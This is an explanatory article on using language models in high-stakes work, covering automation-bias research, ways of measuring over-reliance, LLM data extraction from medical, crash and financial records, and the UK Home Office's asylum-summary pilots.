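# Language models in high-stakes decisions: decision support, training and the risk of over-reliance

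## What is model-based decision support, and what counts as over-reliance?

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage plausibly. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions, producing products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The same model can summarise a medical file, draft a letter to a court and suggest a diagnosis. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls systems with such a wide range of uses general-purpose AI. Hospitals, welfare agencies, courts and military staffs use or are testing such models in work that leads to decisions about people.

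Some of that work is clerical. An agency may hold thousands of case notes that nobody has time to read, and a model can go through them and fill in a database with the date of each incident, the drug, the dose and the outcome. This is called structured extraction, and the schema is the list of fields to fill, with the type and permitted values of each. Summarising a long file is a less structured version of the same task. Decision support is software that supplies information or a recommendation to a person who makes the final decision, as when a doctor describes a patient and asks what the illness might be. In practice, clerical work and decision support overlap, since a caseworker who reads only the summary relies on the model's account of the file. Models also simulate people for training. A student can interview a model playing a patient or a client, and an officer can plan against a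 model playing the enemy.

All of these uses are open to hallucination, which is model output that its source or the facts do not support. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, a position paper by Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), mentions lawyers who filed a brief citing six court decisions that did not exist. The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, a person who reviews or approves the output before it takes effect, but this only helps if the person notices when the output is bad.

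A decision is high-stakes when a mistake does serious harm, is hard to reverse, and falls on someone other than the person deciding. Refusing an asylum claim meets all three conditions, as does sending a patient home with a missed heart attack. Because of the last condition, the person best placed to check a model's output is often not the one harmed by a wrong answer. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that excessive reliance on automated systems has hurt both users and bystanders, in cases ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

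### Automation bias

Over-reliance on automation is an older problem than language models, and the vocabulary for it comes from aviation. Airlines and regulators automated cockpits heavily because investigators kept tracing accidents to human error. By the 1990s flight computers were calculating routes and diagnosing faults as well as flying the plane, and psychologists began to ask how this affected pilots. In the cockpit study *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised aircraft fly scenarios in which relying on the automation could lead to errors. They used the term "automation bias" for mistakes that come from treating automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking". Researchers now use it for the tendency to accept automated output instead of checking for oneself, and to discount evidence against that output.

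Over-reliance produces two kinds of mistake. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because a fire warning light came on, even though the other instruments looked normal. An error of omission is missing something because the system did not flag it, as when a pilot overlooks a falling gauge reading because no alarm sounded. In a hospital, a doctor may prescribe a wrong dose that the software proposed, or fail to notice an allergy that the summary left out.

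Skitka measured both in *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, her final report to NASA on this work. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights, following a target with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Skitka set the aid to stay silent at six of the 100 events and to give a wrong instruction at six others. She told the students that the aid could fail but the gauges never did.

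Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, against 0.18 for students who had no aid and so had to watch the gauges themselves. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. But the group with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. The aid gained them about eleven correct responses on the 88 events where it worked properly and lost them about six on the other twelve. Much of the later literature concerns this pattern, in which a tool can improve the average and still cause errors that would not have happened without it.

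The students followed the aid's bad instructions even though they underestimated its accuracy. They guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

Skitka's experiment is an early error-injection trial, in which researchers plant known errors in the advice to see who follows them. Researchers can't plant errors in advice about real patients or defendants, so studies in medicine and law mostly ask participants to judge vignettes, which are written cases, usually fictitious.

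Two reviews extended the idea beyond aviation. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, brought automation bias together with complacency, the failure to monitor a system closely enough, which earlier researchers had mostly studied separately. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in a review also titled *Automation bias*, focused on health care. They retrieved 13,821 papers and found 74 that met their criteria. Most of the research showed better overall performance with decision support, as Skitka had found, but many studies had not looked for the new errors that the software introduced, which Skitka had also found.

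Bengio and colleagues think the concept of automation bias still applies to language models, and report that evidence of it in work with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. Their main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, and when they held more favourable attitudes towards AI. The size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. Researchers still have little access to data on how people use these systems outside experiments, and very few studies follow the same users over time.

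### Four outcomes and two rates

Over-reliance means following a system where it is wrong or beyond its competence. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that this is a behaviour, not an attitude. Trust is a state of mind, and it does not always match reliance, as was the case for Skitka's students. Someone may distrust a system but still follow it because the queue is long. Ibrahim and colleagues also distinguish over-reliance, a failure in a particular case, from dependence, a habit of letting the system do one's thinking. Dependence can lead to deskilling, the loss of a skill through relying on a system to perform it.

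Researchers measure over-reliance by comparing what the model advised with what the person did. Suppose a model is right in 85 of 100 cases, and the user follows 80 of the 85 right answers and 10 of the 15 wrong ones. The user rejects the other five wrong answers and finds the correct ones alone.

| | Model right (85 cases) | Model wrong (15 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| User follows the advice | 80: appropriate reliance | 10: over-reliance |
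| User rejects the advice | 5: under-reliance | 5: appropriate reliance |

The over-reliance rate is the share of the model's wrong answers that the user follows, here 10/15, or about 67%. The under-reliance rate is the share of the model's right answers that the user rejects, here 5/85, or about 6%. A user who followed every right answer and rejected every wrong one would score zero on both.

This user finishes with 80 + 5 = 85 correct answers, the same score as someone who accepts every answer unread. By checking, the user corrected five of the model's errors but introduced five new ones. An auditor who saw only the final accuracy could not tell this careful user from one who never opened a file.

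Let *p* be the model's accuracy, *u* the under-reliance rate and *o* the over-reliance rate, and assume that anyone who rejects a wrong answer then gets the case right. The user's accuracy is *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*). This is better than accepting every answer only if (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*) is larger than *pu*, meaning that the user corrects more wrong answers than they reject right ones. If a model is right 98 times in 100, even a reviewer who catches both errors does worse than accepting every answer if they also reject three right ones. The more accurate the model, the fewer right answers a reviewer can reject before this happens. The condition is stricter when a question has many possible answers, because rejecting a wrong answer does not guarantee finding the right one.

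Accuracy also counts all errors equally. Five missed strokes lower the score by the same five points as five unnecessary scans, though no hospital would consider them equally serious.

Real users can do much worse than the one in the table. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, and gave them advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the listings so that 75% of the advice was right. Participants who saw only the overall advice were right 61.8% of the time, and those who also saw separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications, with explanations, were right 66.9% of the time. Both groups would have done better by always following the advice. Across the study, people rejected right advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so overriding the advice was more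 than twice as likely to create an error as to fix one.

The extra information raised both accuracy and over-reliance. People who saw only the overall advice followed it in about 56% of the cases where it was wrong. With the fuller display, that rose to about 65%, while under-reliance fell from 32% to 23%. Participants had become more likely to agree with the advice, which raised their accuracy because the advice was usually right. A rise in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that people have become better at spotting errors. The study cannot show whether the model helped participants, because no group worked without advice. The participants were also not professionals, and pricing used cars is a low-stakes task.

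Both rates may count answers that the user would have given without the advice, including some of the ten wrong answers followed in the table. Schemmer and colleagues proposed a stricter count in 2023, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes. Researchers record the person's own answer before showing the advice, then look only at cases where one was right and the other wrong. Over-reliance then means giving up a correct answer for a wrong one. If the user in the table had already reached the same wrong answer in six of the ten cases, the advice misled them in four of the nine cases where they had started out right, and the rate drops from 67% to 44%.

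Researchers have not settled on one method. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that ten used the simple rates, ten used the stricter count and two used a third scheme. In 20 of the 22, at least one experiment asked people for their own answer before showing them the advice. This step helps with measurement, but it closely resembles cognitive forcing, a known remedy for over-reliance that makes people think before accepting advice. Such studies may therefore understate how often people follow wrong advice at work, where nothing requires them to answer first.

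Under-reliance can be a larger problem than over-reliance. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of quiz teams with AI helpers, teams failed to use correct help in 3.9% of the cases where it could have rescued them, and gave up a correct answer because of the AI in 1.7% of the cases where they had one. Under-reliance can also kill people. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis. It compares the model's advice with what the person would have produced alone, which is arguably the fairer test for a hospital choosing between an imperfect model and a tired registrar.

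### What changes with a language model

Older decision support tools did narrow tasks, such as sounding an alarm when two drugs interact or turning a few measurements into a probability. Kate Goddard's thesis on prescribing software describes systems built from chains of if-then rules or from probability calculations. It also covers ScriptSwitch, which showed British family doctors a recommended prescription. They could accept it, edit their original prescription, or issue the original unchanged. A hospital can test such a tool on past cases to measure how often it is wrong. Each click also records whether the doctor followed or rejected the advice.

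Little of this carries over to language models. People can ask a language model anything, so there is no fixed set of cases on which to measure it and no single error rate to tell the user. The 75% figure in the used-car study existed only because the researchers picked the listings. Performance is also uneven. Bengio and colleagues describe leading systems that answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count the objects in a picture. A good answer to a hard question is therefore weaker evidence than one would expect that the model will get the next, easier one right.

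A language model's wrong answers also sound as confident as its right ones, which may make automation bias worse. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

Reliance is also hard to define when a model's answer is several paragraphs long. Ibrahim and colleagues imagine a user choosing between two options who accepts the model's argument but picks the option it did not recommend. It is unclear whether that person relied on the model. In a long conversation, the model's early replies may also shape how the user frames the problem before it recommends anything. For such cases, they propose judging reliance by results, so that a person over-relies if they used the model and did not get the outcome they wanted. This test works tolerably for code but seems much less convincing for medicine or military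 planning, where sound advice is sometimes followed by a bad outcome and poor advice by a lucky one.

Ibrahim and colleagues concede that there is little evidence of over-reliance on language models in practice, and attribute this partly to a lack of suitable measures. They used three language models to identify which of 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, involved people relying on an AI system without adequate checking. Such cases made up a sustained share of the reports from 2015 to 2025, and their number rose as AI spread. But the count covers every kind of AI and only failures that somebody noticed and reported, so it cannot show how often over-reliance occurs.

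## How does a language model turn a mass of documents into usable data?

Hospitals and public agencies record much of what they know about people as free text, which a database cannot count or sort. At the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, junior doctors built a research database of 1,716 people with inflammatory bowel disease, a chronic illness that raises the risk of bowel cancer. They read each patient's notes, typically about 270, and typed what they found into fixed fields. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026) rebuilt part of this database with a language model and timed clinicians as they checked the output. Their system contains most of the steps that other extraction projects use.

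### From notes to database fields

Someone first has to write the schema and decide what counts as evidence for each field. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026) started with a one-line question about whether a patient has interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs. The final version had a dozen rules. For instance, the answer is yes if the patient takes either of two named drugs, and the assessment and plan section takes priority if parts of a note conflict. A lung specialist revised each question three to five times on the notes of ten patients, until the model got every answer right, and then tested the final version on the notes of 100 other patients.

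Experts often find such rules hard to put into words. For *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026), Sivaraman, Turnham and colleagues worked with seven cancer research teams for eight months. Only two of the 14 extraction tasks the teams attempted succeeded without substantial revision. The clinicians knew which notes to trust and which to discount, but struggled to turn that judgement into instructions.

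The schema also has to control the form of the output. In *Improving reliability and accuracy of structured data extraction*, Poser, Klimas and colleagues (2026) asked a model in plain words for a table with fixed columns, and it misnamed columns 113 times across 30 outputs. Stricter wording raised this to 147. The number fell to zero when they used the structured output functions that model providers offer, which force each answer into the schema. These functions guarantee only the form of an answer, so a model can still enter "No" for a patient who has cancer.

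The next step is to choose which documents the model will process. Neuse and colleagues dropped notes whose titles clinicians considered irrelevant and split the rest into chunks. Other systems run a new search of the record for each question. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) compared giving the model as many recent notes as would fit with searching for the 50 documents closest in meaning to the question. The search recovered at least as many relevant facts while processing 69% less text. But if this step leaves out an essential note, later steps cannot recover it.

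Each chunk then goes to the model with general instructions, the field definitions, and the patient's age and sex. Worked examples in the prompt can help a lot. In *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports*, Chu, Ilager and colleagues (2026) extracted data from reports of outages at Amazon's cloud service. With two examples in the prompt, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right location in 96% of reports, up from 78%. The instructions also need to allow an empty answer. *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records* describes a prompt that told the model to write "Not documented" wherever a value was absent or ambiguous, and to include a supporting snippet of text with every value. The bowel disease system likewise returned each value with a quotation and the number of the note it came from.

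Neuse and colleagues ran the extraction in two stages, because some questions only make sense once others are answered. The first stage covers fields that apply to every patient, such as whether they have ever had cancer. Activation rules then switch on the fields that those answers make relevant, so the model looks for a type of cancer treatment only in patients with a history of cancer. This saves computing and probably also reduces invented answers, since the model never gets a question about a tumour the patient never had. But if the first stage misses the cancer, every field that depends on it stays empty.

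Simple programs can check the output before anyone sees it, for example by testing whether a date is real or whether a quotation appears in the note. Posta, Figler and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure, Scalable Large Language Model–Based System (CIDER)*, describe a system that retries a report up to three times if the output breaks the required format. Checking quotations catches invented evidence but not misread evidence. A model can accurately quote a sentence about a father's cancer and still record the cancer as the patient's own. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a research review that used language models to extract data from published reports, traced all 18,273 supporting quotations to their sources, yet about 3% of the audited fields were wrong.

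Different notes often give different values for the same field. A patient may be a non-smoker in one note and a smoker in another from five years later, and both may be right. A resolver function, a rule fixed in advance for each field, selects the value to use. It might keep the latest value for smoking status and the earliest for the date of diagnosis.

Finally, a person reviews the result. In the bowel disease system, the screen lists each field with the proposed value and a timeline of the notes behind it. One click opens the full note with the relevant passage highlighted. The reviewer accepts or corrects the value, and the database stores it.

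### Time and accuracy in the bowel disease study

Neuse and colleagues tested the system with four annotators: two residents, a fellow and a medical student. Each handled 20 patients, ten by searching the notes by hand and ten by correcting the model's output. The median time per patient fell from 9.4 minutes by hand to 3.6 with the model's output, and the time for the date of diagnosis alone fell from about 65 seconds to 13. The researchers estimated a typical saving of 5.27 minutes per patient, which would come to about 150 hours for all 1,716 patients in the database.

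The annotators were also more accurate with the model, getting 185 of 207 values right (89%), compared with 142 (68%) by hand. The gains were largest for fields that required combining information from several notes, while accuracy was about the same either way for obvious ones such as smoking history. Neuse and colleagues suggest that people searching hundreds of notes under time pressure stop at the first plausible value or miss a mention altogether. The model entered a value where the reference had none in 13 of 1,063 cases (1.2%). That figure excludes other errors, such as wrong dates.

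The direction of these results seems solid, but their size is less certain. Four people from one clinic are a small sample, and the 207 answers are not independent, since each annotator contributed many of them. The paper reports a gain in accuracy of 21.3 percentage points, but the raw counts give 20.8. It also gives two confidence intervals for the gain, 10.2 to 31.6 in the text and 7.5 to 31.5 under the chart, both of which exclude zero.

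The reference standard was one experienced clinician's reading of the records. One passage reports that it matched 81% of the values on which independent raters agreed, and another that it matched every value on which both manual annotators agreed. Some of the annotators' apparent errors may therefore be errors in the reference. Such reference errors are common. Nachbar, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, rechecked part of a radiotherapy research database and found that about 7.5% of the values entered by staff needed correction. Staff had also left one date field blank for 24 patients, and 23 of the missing dates were in the notes.

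It is also unclear how many of the model's mistakes the human reviewers caught, because the study scored the model alone and the model with annotators on different sets of fields. Alone, Google's MedGemma 3 averaged 69.3% over 12 fields, three of which counted as zero because it had extracted nothing for them. It averaged 92% on the other nine. Neither figure can be compared with the 89% from the test with annotators.

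The most serious weakness is that the review screen gave annotators nothing to review when the pipeline missed a value, so they had no way of knowing that anything was missing. The students in Skitka's study could still check the gauges when the aid gave no alert. The annotators saved time partly because they didn't search the notes, but that search is how they would have found the missing value.

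### What 86% accuracy means for one report

In *Who Fails Where?*, Li, Deslandes and colleagues (2026) got nearly the opposite result. They extracted 185 fields from each of 49 ultrasound reports on endometriosis, a condition in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. The best of three models, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss with 20 billion parameters, filled 86.02% of the fields correctly, while a clinical research assistant working by hand filled 98.40% correctly.

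With 185 fields, 86% accuracy means an average of about 26 wrong fields per report, compared with three for the assistant. Over all 49 reports, that comes to nearly 1,270 wrong values, compared with about 145. A few reports scored below 65%, meaning at least 65 wrong fields each. Li and colleagues warn that a reviewer used to occasional errors may not notice when a report is this bad. Even at 99% accuracy, only about one report in six would have all 185 fields right if errors were independent.

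Differences in the task can explain why the two studies seem to conflict. In the bowel disease study, the information was scattered over hundreds of notes, and people working by hand missed much of it. In the ultrasound study, it was all in one report, so the work involved little searching and was mostly interpretation and careful data entry.

The model and the assistant also failed on different fields. The model did best on dates (97.3%) and numbers (92.7%), and worst on free text (80.0%) and categories (77.3%), where it had trouble with negation and with different names for the same thing. Weighting these figures by the number of fields of each type gives about 78%, which does not quite match the overall score. Telling the model which seven fields mattered most barely helped. The assistant mostly broke formatting rules, for example by not splitting a correctly read three-dimensional measurement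 across three fields. A program can catch that kind of mistake, but it cannot detect that a well-formed "yes" should have been "no". Li and colleagues therefore recommend automatic checks for the mechanical fields and human review for those that need interpretation.

The accuracy figure also counts a field as correct when both the model and the reference leave it blank. When most fields are empty, a system can score well while missing much of the recorded information, so researchers often report two other measures. Suppose 10 of 100 patients have had cancer, and a model flags 12 patients, 8 of them correctly.

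- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. The model is right about the 8 patients and about 86 of the 90 who never had cancer, so it scores 94%.
- Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flagged patients who really had cancer: 8 of 12, or 67%.
- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of patients with cancer whom the model flagged: 8 of 10, or 80%.

A model that answered "no" for everyone would still be 90% accurate, with a sensitivity of zero.

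In *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction*, Martin, Lee and colleagues (2026) used language models to look for other illnesses in the notes of 10,659 hospital patients in Calgary. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, found 97% of cases (its sensitivity), but only 40% of its findings were correct (its precision). The largest, with 70 billion, had almost the same sensitivity and a precision of 70%. High sensitivity with low precision may be acceptable if a person checks every finding, but it would make an unchecked count of patients with diabetes much too high.

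### Do stronger models fix this?

The bowel disease and endometriosis studies both used small models that hospitals can run on their own computers, so patients' records stay in-house. Larger commercial models do better on some tasks, but the task seems to matter at least as much. Chen and colleagues found that seven of 12 models, most of them from 2024 and early 2025, matched lung specialists on yes/no questions about a single note, where the specialists averaged 96.2%. They also tested two of these models on picking the type of lung disease from a list, and the two scored 88% and 91%.

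In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used two Anthropic models to fill in a heart-procedure registry, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 answering the more complex questions and the older Claude Haiku 3.5 the simple ones. Of the models' 4,214 answers about 25 patients, 89.6% were correct, which still means about 15 wrong answers per patient. Two certified registry abstractors, working independently, agreed on about 98% of answers. That is far above the 70% agreement between raters in the bowel disease study, so trained people can evidently extract data reliably from messy records. The models' task was also made easier because abstractors had already chosen which documents to supply for each question. Carta Healthcare conducted the study and employs the abstractors whose answers served as the reference.

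| Study | Source documents | Easiest fields | Hardest fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | One ultrasound report | Dates, 97% | Categories, 77% |
| Posta and colleagues | One pathology report | Sex, 99.5% | Tumour size, 78% |
| Matheson and colleagues | Selected documents from a whole record | Drugs given and events, 96% | Timing of events, 62% |

Dates were the easiest fields to extract from the ultrasound reports but among the hardest in the heart registry. In a single report, the model usually only has to copy a date. In a whole record, the triage note, the ambulance handover and the bill may each give a different arrival time, and the model has to work out which is right. The models got the arrival time right for 20% of patients. They were told to decline to answer when unsure, but did so only 1% of the time.

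With newer models, leaving facts out seems to be a bigger problem than making them up. Cahoon and colleagues tested nine models on questions that a doctor might ask when admitting a patient, using records with a median of 400 notes. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, recovered 78% of the facts in the reference answers. In a sample of answers across the models, 99.2% of the stated facts were faithful to the record. A reviewer who checked each statement against its source would find very few errors in such answers, but would not discover the missing facts.

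Models from mid-2026 still have trouble when the record does not settle the question. In *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the best overall score of 16 models. It scored 0.76 where the right answer was yes, and 0.67 both where the record was ambiguous and where it lacked the answer. Some others dropped much further, including Kimi K2.7 Code, which fell from 0.74 to 0.35 where the record lacked the answer.

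### Police reports and missing information

Outside medicine, *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (Bharati, Khatri and Bharati, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, on the police narratives of 4,194 fatal crashes in Arkansas. For each crash, the models had to fill in six fields, such as collision type, lighting and whether it happened in a work zone. They had to code a field as "unknown" if the narrative did not support an answer.

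The models entered "unknown" for more than half of the values. Their other answers matched the official database 88% to 95% of the time. If every "unknown" counts as a mismatch, the best model agreed with the database on 38.5% of values. A crude program that searched for words such as "rear-end" and "pedestrian" reached 57.1%, and entering the most common value for each field reached 76.5%. Entering the most common value is useless for safety work, since it would never find a crash in a work zone. But the keyword program did about as well as the best model on a measure that corrects for agreement by chance.

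This is weak evidence against the models, because the narratives averaged only 35 words and many probably did not mention the lighting or the road surface, while the official coders worked from the full crash report. The researchers also uploaded a whole year of narratives at a time through ordinary chat websites, which may have hurt performance. A project that needs the lighting conditions should get them from another source rather than buy a stronger model. Matheson's models rarely declined to answer, so the results also suggest that how often a model leaves a field blank depends heavily on the task and the instructions.

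### Agreement between models as a check

Running several models on the same document and comparing their answers is an easy way to look for errors. Poser and colleagues ran early-2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 30 clinic reports about multiple sclerosis, and kept a value when at least two of the three agreed. The best single model differed from the reference on 9.6% of 540 values, and the consensus on 6.7%. The researchers reviewed each of the consensus differences and judged eight to be real errors (1.48% of all values), compared with 11 for neurologists. Both consensus figures are probably lower than they would be on new reports, because the researchers had refined the prompt on the same 30.

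Disagreement can also expose mistakes in the reference data. Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, had seven models extract measurements from 18 research papers, five times each. When nearly all the models disagreed with the published dataset, the dataset was sometimes wrong. The best model, GPT-5.5, got 95.7% of values right. Across all seven models, 76.4% of values were right in all five runs, 19.2% in only some runs, and 4.4% in none. Repeating the run and taking the majority answer can fix some of the values that varied between runs, but not those that were wrong every time.

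Voting between models has the same limit. If two models each made mistakes independently on 10% of cases, both would be wrong on only 1%. In practice, models tend to make the same mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that when two models judged the same claims, they wrongly agreed on 13.3% of the false ones.

A pipeline can also cause shared errors itself. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, Gun (2026) had four models check 15,600 American company filings for numerical limits in covenants, which are promises a borrower makes to a lender, such as keeping debt below four times earnings. Other models then read a sample of the filings in full, and Gun settled their disagreements. About 5% of the filings that all four original models had marked as having no limit did state one.

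Gun traced all 16 misses in the sample to rules that the four models shared. In five cases, the selection step had left out the relevant passage, and in eight, the prompt did not cover that kind of clause. In two, the limit was a formula, which the pipeline did not count as a number. In the last case, all four models found the right answer, but the quotation check deleted it each time. The source sentence ran across a page break, and the models' quotations left out the page number and header, so the check could not find an exact match.

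A common way to save labour is to accept the answers the models agree on and send only the disagreements to a person. In Gun's sample, this would have missed all these errors, so somebody also has to check a random sample of the agreed answers against the full documents. What the models agreed on is worth checking too. In the crash study, all six models gave the same answer about lighting for 99.5% of crashes, but nearly all of those answers were "unknown".

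### How the data reach decisions

Extracted data can go into case-file summaries and training scenarios, but much of it goes into registries, which are databases of everyone with a given condition or procedure. Matheson and colleagues studied heart registries that American hospitals use for quality reporting, research and submissions to regulators. A hospital needs accurate arrival times to measure how quickly it treats heart attacks, but the models got the arrival time right for one patient in five.

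Models can also fill gaps in manually entered data. Posta and colleagues ran their model on 2,073 Hungarian pathology reports and got candidate values for 713 of the 1,136 tumour stages missing from the manual database. If these values are right, this is a large improvement for very little work. But there were no manual entries to score them against, so a registry that adopts them should at least mark them as unverified.

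Transport agencies use crash databases to choose which roads to improve and which safety measures to fund. Bharati and colleagues describe earlier research in which police narratives revealed work-zone crashes that the official field had missed. Extraction with language models could make such checks routine, provided that the errors are not all in the same direction, because collecting more records does not reduce an error they all share. For example, when Gun's pipeline covered only the main text of company filings, the share stating a covenant limit appeared to rise by about 13 percentage points between 2000–2006 and 2020–2025. When it also counted the loan contracts attached to some filings, the rise shrank to under 8 points. The four models disagreed about as often in both versions, so their level of agreement could not reveal that the first version overstated the trend.

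Screening for clinical trials affects individual patients more directly. According to *Translating evidence into practice*, only about 7% of adults with cancer join treatment studies. Staff still look for candidates largely by reading records, because symptoms and other illnesses are often buried in the notes. A model can do this screening more accurately than staff. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* describes RECTIFIER, a system that judged 13 entry criteria for a heart failure trial with 97.9% to 100% accuracy, compared with 91.7% to 100% for trained staff.

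If the model wrongly proposes a patient, staff will probably notice when they check the record, but nobody checks the record of a patient it misses, and that patient never hears about the trial. In *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer*, which covered 341 patient-trial pairs, the three models had sensitivities of 83% to 92%, so they missed about one in 12 to one in six suitable matches. The models and the human reviewers disagreed more often on longer criteria.

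## What goes wrong when model summaries enter asylum, social-work and court files?

A prose summary can omit important evidence without leaving a visible gap, whereas a database built from case notes has empty fields that a reader can ask about. Suppose an asylum interview runs to 50 pages, and on page 31 the claimant mentions in passing that the police once held her for two days. The model's one-page summary covers her political activity, the threats she received and her journey, and leaves out the detention. Every sentence is true, but the detention may have been her best evidence that she would be in danger if she went back. The omission amounts to treating it as irrelevant, and the caseworker cannot tell from the summary that anything is missing.

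A caseworker can check a statement in a summary within seconds if a page reference points her to the passage behind it. Checking for omissions takes far longer because she has to read the whole transcript, and by then the summary has saved her very little time. In tests on hospital records by Cahoon and colleagues, summaries contained few false statements but left out many facts.

Asylum interviews are probably harder to summarise than hospital notes. A claim can depend on a hesitation or on two slightly inconsistent answers, and a fluent summary tends to obscure both. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion that the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group commissioned from barristers, cites research from 2024 in which language models neglected material in the middle of long texts and struggled with what a narrator only implied. Newer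 models may do better on both, but the British government's summarisation tool reportedly runs on a model from 2024.

### The Home Office pilots

The Home Office, the British ministry that decides asylum claims, tested two tools between May and December 2024 and published the results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). One tool summarises the transcript of a claimant's interview. The other is a chat assistant that searches the ministry's notes on conditions in different countries and summarises what it finds.

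| | Case summarisation | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers with and without the tool | 60 and 15, then 45 and 15 | 50 and 30 |
| Cases logged with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| In use by all asylum caseworkers | Since April 2026 | Since July 2025 |

The time savings in the summarisation pilot are large, but caseworkers logged their own times and the ministry chose the offices because they were available. The bigger problem is that technical specialists read every summary before any caseworker saw it, and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or had information missing. Those cases went ahead without a summary. The pilot therefore provides almost no evidence of what caseworkers do with a bad summary.

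Another widely quoted figure is that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. Only 26 people answered that survey, so the figure represents about six caseworkers. Of the 26, 77% thought the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information. Some interviewees complained that the summaries had no references to the transcript, which limited the time they saved. The designers had left references out to keep the pilot technically simple.

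The Home Office had assessors review a sample of decisions from each group. They upheld a similar proportion in both, and none of the faults they found related to the tool. But the published evaluation does not give the sample size, and a pilot this small could easily miss a serious effect. If a poor summary led to a wrong decision in one case in 100, there would be about three such decisions among the 334 cases, and the assessors reviewed only some of the cases. The legal opinion argues for a more direct test of how often the tools picked out or missed the material facts.

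The pilot also did not show whether some groups of claimants fared worse than others. Outcomes for the most common nationality did not differ significantly between caseworkers with and without summaries, but the numbers were too small to test every group. The evaluation does not break down the rejected 9% by nationality, language or type of error, so it is unclear whether those errors mostly affected one group, such as people who had spoken through an interpreter.

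The Home Office checked for over-reliance on the summaries by interviewing 11 caseworkers, none of whom felt that a summary had influenced their decision. This is weak evidence, since Skitka's students relied on their aid more than their opinion of it suggested. And if a summary leaves out a fact that the caseworker never sees elsewhere, she cannot report how the omission affected her decision.

The evidence on the search tool's accuracy is even weaker, because it consists of users' opinions. Of 39 people surveyed, 79% were confident that its answers reflected the country notes, and 5% (about two people) were not. The Home Office published no count of wrong answers.

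### The dispute over human review

Ministers' main defence is that a person decides every claim. Alex Norris, then the minister responsible, told Parliament in a written answer that caseworkers cannot use the summarisation tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence first (*Asylum*, Norris 2026). The ministry's quality checks cover whether the caseworker considered every document. In an earlier answer, Norris said that the Cabinet Office's evaluation specialists had reviewed and agreed the methods used in the pilots.

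Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, reply that a human signature at the end does not solve the problem, because the tools shape what the caseworker sees beforehand. They also note that caseworkers do not have to check a summary against the transcript. The legal opinion questions whether the government's two claims are compatible. According to the opinion, if caseworkers read everything, it is hard to see where the saving comes from, which raises the suspicion that they rely on the summaries instead. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, makes the same point about the 23 minutes, which the Home Office measured on the task of reviewing the transcript itself.

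This argument is strong but not conclusive. The Home Office gives the saving as 32%, which implies that caseworkers took about 72 minutes per transcript without a summary and about 49 with one. Forty-nine minutes is enough to read 50 pages, though not very carefully. People can read a story faster when they already know its outline, and users described the summary as a refresher. But the same figures would fit a caseworker who read half the transcript closely and skipped the rest. To find out which happened, the Home Office would need records of which pages people opened, or a trial that deliberately left important facts out of some summaries.

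The legal opinion proposes an index instead of a summary. It would list, for example, the paragraphs in which the claimant describes torture. An index can miss a passage too, but caseworkers have to read the transcript to use it, and may come across what it missed. The opinion also calls for an audit trail of what caseworkers read, and for claimants to see the summary before the decision. Claimants are the people most likely to notice an omission, but at present they can correct only the record of their interview and cannot see the summary.

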